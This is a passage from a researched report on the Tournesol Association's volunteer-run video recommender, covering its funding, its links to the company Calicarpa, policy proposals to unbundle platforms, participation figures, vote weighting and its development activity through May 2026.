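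The settings also involve political choices, such as how much influence to give untrusted people, how far a minority can hold back a video and what score a video needs. Publishing these numbers lets people criticise them but does not give contributors the power to change them. People who disagree can copy the code and start a rival platform. By March 2025, GitHub users had made 49 copies of the main repository. A rival could also use the public comparisons, but it would lack the private ones and have to attract its own users.

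Outsiders cannot audit private comparisons, and the papers treat them as a possible route for attacks. Giving them half the usual voting right reduces this risk without removing it. It also gives less influence to people with good reason to keep their judgments private, such as fear of retaliation.

Because the scores include private comparisons, nobody outside Tournesol can fully reproduce them from the public data. Contributors have to trust that the association's server stores the private judgments correctly and runs the published code. In the 2024 revision, Hoang and colleagues suggest spreading the calculations across contributors' computers so that contributors could check the results, but they also leave this to future work.

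## Volunteers, donations and reach without advertising, 2021 to 2026

The association has to keep its server running, maintain the code and attract people to compare videos, all without advertising revenue. In the 2021 white paper, Hoang and colleagues thank the many volunteers who had contributed code and comparisons. They also say the association was looking for money to hire "top developers" to make the platform easier to use, more secure and able to handle more people.

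No source seems to record any paid employees, grants, annual budget or donation total for the Tournesol Association, so it is unclear whether it ever hired anyone. Its committee must keep accounts, so annual figures should exist, but they do not appear to be public.

### Donations and donated work

By March 2025 the main code repository listed three ways to donate, which Ecosyste.ms records as a project on the French crowdfunding site KissKissBankBank, a PayPal account and a donation page on Tournesol's own website. The Ecosyste.ms entry doesn't include the crowdfunding campaign's date, target or amount raised. In May 2026, five years after the white paper, the project was still seeking donations, and used its Firefox page to ask users for "a small contribution" towards the extension's development.

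Tournesol's computing costs are probably low. In August 2023, according to Hoang and colleagues, a single server with four CPU cores and no graphics processor did all the calculations, which they say limits the algorithms Tournesol can use. Professional programmers would cost far more than such a server, so donated work probably matters more to the project than donated money.

Organisations did some of that work. VentureBeat reported in 2022 that EPFL had contributed to the code, as had two technology startups, PolyConseil and Kleis, through their "Tech for Good" program. It did not report how many hours they gave or which parts they wrote. If the companies' employees did this during working hours, some of Tournesol's programmers were paid, though not by the association. EPFL also stayed involved in the research, since three of the August 2023 paper's nine authors list it as an affiliation.

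### Calicarpa

According to OnlineInfo.ch's *Calicarpa Sàrl*, which reproduces data from the Swiss commercial register, Hoang's other affiliation in that paper, Calicarpa, is a limited-liability company in Ecublens, near Lausanne, with a capital of 21,000 Swiss francs. It was active in May 2026. Its registered purpose covers consulting, training, software development and events, including work on artificial intelligence and information security.

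Calicarpa's address is care of El-Mhamdi. According to his Swiss Cyber Storm speaker biography, Sébastien Rouault co-founded the company in 2023 and is its chief technology officer. DeepEnrich, a site that republishes professional profiles, lists Hoang as co-founder and chief executive since April 2023, nine months after he left EPFL. All three signed the 2021 white paper and gave the Tournesol Association as an affiliation.

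No source shows money, staff or code passing between the company and the association. According to Hoang's profile, Calicarpa protects clients from vulnerable or compromised third-party software, which is a different business from recommending videos. The company may help Tournesol indirectly by giving Hoang an income while he volunteers, but this is a guess. If the association ever bought services from Calicarpa, Hoang, as its president, would have an interest on both sides of the contract. The association's statutes may cover such cases.

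Nothing connects Faucon with the company. The profile lists him as a co-host of the Robustly Beneficial podcast, which confirms that he was "Louis". It also lists Hoang as president of Tournesol since April 2021, so Hoang has apparently held the post since the association began.

### The case against commercial incentives

Hoang told VentureBeat that the oversight of large algorithms was "frustratingly poor". Organised disinformation campaigns exploit recommenders, but he argued that even without such campaigns the pursuit of viewing time favours "sensationalist, divisive, and angering content". He added that people who never use social media also have a stake, because recommenders influence everyone around them.

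He did not expect legislation to be enough. In 2022, successive drafts of the European Union's AI Act had softened its language on recommenders. In the United States, the Social Media NUDGE Act, a bill to find ways to slow the spread of harmful material without judging its content, had stalled in Congress.

Tournesol avoids the incentive that Hoang describes, since the association earns nothing when people watch for longer. This doesn't guarantee good recommendations, because contributors may prefer divisive videos and donors may have preferences of their own. Without public accounts, outsiders cannot tell whether the association depends on a few large donors.

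People who follow a Tournesol recommendation still watch the video on YouTube, which makes money from advertising, and their viewing gives YouTube more data for its own recommender.

Much wider influence would require large platforms to use Tournesol's scores, and Hoang called persuading them "a huge challenge". He wanted to show first that Tournesol could reliably identify the best videos. Even that might not persuade them, because a platform paid for attention would lose revenue if better recommendations led people to watch less.

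### A legal route to the platforms

Anne Alombert, a philosopher and member of France's national digital council, proposes a way around this obstacle in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (Alombert, 2024), a note the council published in March 2024. The note cites the Tournesol Association's work as evidence that citizens can run a recommender based on their judgments of quality. Alombert imagines many such systems, run by newspapers, universities, political parties or groups of enthusiasts. Users would choose among them much as French readers choose between the conservative *Le Figaro* and the communist *L'Humanité*, and would know whose criteria they were following.

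For this to work, the law would have to "unbundle" social networks by requiring them to let outside services take over functions such as recommendation and moderation. Alombert compares this to the rule that made France Télécom open its copper telephone lines to competitors. An independent authority would set the terms, and courts could review them. She says only one legal step remains, but recalls that France Télécom resisted.

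Unbundling would suit Tournesol because it would not depend on YouTube's goodwill, but it could be expensive. Alombert accepts that platforms might receive compensation, as telephone companies do, and wants prices that small organisations can afford. Even a low price could be a problem for an association that relies on donations, unless it received some of the public support for research that she recommends. She concedes that new recommenders could be as harmful as the old ones, and wants regulators to penalise business models that exploit users' attention and data.

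The note shows that Tournesol had some standing in French policy debates by 2024, but it is thin evidence about the platform itself because Alombert reports no results on the quality of the recommendations or their effect on viewers. Her proposal also differs from Tournesol's main approach, which combines everyone's judgments into one public score for each video. The association seems to support the broader cause, since AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates platforms' algorithms, lists it on a page about algorithmic pluralism, along with the head of Radio France and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

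### How many people it reaches

In 2022 Hoang told VentureBeat that a lack of data was "by far" the main limitation. The fullest later figures are from August 2023, when Hoang and colleagues reported over 137,000 comparisons by over 7,000 contributors on over 27,000 videos. Contributors were adding more than 2,000 comparisons a week, about twice the average rate since the website opened. Over 7,000 users received Tournesol's recommendations on the website or through the Chrome and Firefox extensions, and many of them were presumably also contributors.

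The dataset is large for a volunteer project but thinly spread. The average contributor had made about twenty comparisons, and the average video had appeared in about ten. Participation is also uneven. In May 2021, a few contributors had supplied most of the judgments, while the majority had made very few.

According to the white paper, people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day in 2019. If 7,000 people each watched an hour of Tournesol's recommendations every day, their viewing would be seven millionths of that total.

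Part of the difficulty comes from asking contributors to compare videos. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to take more thought than rating a single video, and that fewer contributors may continue as a result. They accept this drawback because comparisons may produce more considered judgments, which research suggests are less biased against people outside one's own group. The extension reduces the effort by letting contributors compare videos they have just watched or save them for later. By May 2026 they could also import their YouTube history.

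Recent user figures cover only Firefox. Tournesol's Firefox extension page showed 1,676 users in August 2025, 1,916 in October and 1,707 in May 2026. These figures suggest a small, fairly stable audience, but they cannot be compared with the 7,000 users of 2023, who included people on Chrome and the website. A May 2024 copy of the Chrome extension page gives a rating of 4.7 out of 5 from 33 reviewers but no number of users. Current totals for users, contributors and comparisons are unconfirmed.

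### Who takes part, and whose judgment counts

More data would not remove every doubt about crowd recommendations, because early votes can influence later ones. VentureBeat cites research on online comments in which a single extra upvote led more people to vote the same way. Sean Taylor, a Facebook social scientist who worked on this question, suggested that people who are unsure may take votes as a sign of quality, or that highly rated posts may attract more attention and therefore more votes.

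Tournesol responds by hiding others' votes from contributors while they compare two videos, a practice already in place by 2022. This makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out, because the extension described in the white paper displays a video's overall score on its YouTube page, where a contributor may have seen it before making a comparison. Recommended videos also still attract more attention, but this doesn't automatically raise their scores, because a comparison can go against a popular video, whereas upvotes can only add up.

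Self-selection is harder to correct. People strongly committed to a cause have more reason to sign up, while others never hear of the project or lack the equipment to take part. Hoang and colleagues expected a surplus of young, technically minded men and proposed giving more weight to contributors from underrepresented groups to offset it. In 2022 they were still looking for a way to do this.

If women make up ten of a hundred contributors and the association wants women and men to have equal influence overall, each woman's judgment must count nine times as much as each man's. Those ten women would have great power over the scores, whether or not they were typical of women. Anyone who falsely claimed to be a woman would also gain nine times as much influence, so the association would have to verify sensitive personal information. This weighting conflicts with Tournesol's effort to limit how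 much any one person can affect the scores.

The association does not seem to have built it. The voting rights that Hoang and colleagues describe in August 2023 do not depend on age or sex. The later 20% quantile rule lets a large enough minority hold a video back, but it does not help smaller groups, and no minority can use it to promote a video that the majority ignores.

Another objection is that the judgments of experts and laypeople count equally. On vaccines or climate change, where misconceptions are common, most contributors may be wrong about which video is reliable. The white paper suggests giving experts more weight within their own fields. It links this to the problem of how to combine the votes of jurors who can each be mistaken, which the French mathematician Condorcet studied in 1785.

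For a yes-or-no question with independent voters, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as a layperson who is right 60% of the time. Someone who is right only half the time should not count at all. The formula supports giving experts more weight, but using it requires knowing how often each person is right, and Tournesol has no agreed set of correct answers to measure this against. Many of Tournesol's questions also concern values, on which expertise in medicine or climate science gives no special authority.

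The project had not built expert weights by August 2023 either. Hoang and colleagues mention vouching for degrees or expertise only as a possible later addition. In 2022 the project was also planning charts to show how groups such as journalists and subject experts had each voted. These would let users see where experts disagreed with everyone else without giving experts' votes more weight. It is unclear whether the developers finished the charts.

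### Activity in 2026

Tournesol released version 3.11.2 of its Firefox extension on 7 May 2026, which is the clearest recent sign of work. The Chrome extension was at version 3.5.2 in February 2024, so someone kept maintaining the software in between.

Ecosyste.ms last checked the main code repository twenty minutes after a change on 15 March 2025, so its record does not show whether programming continued. The repository then had 140 open issues and was not archived.

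Tournesol was therefore still under development in spring 2026. No later release, accounts or announcement has been found, so it is unconfirmed whether the platform and the association were still active at the end of the year. There is also no sign that the association has dissolved.
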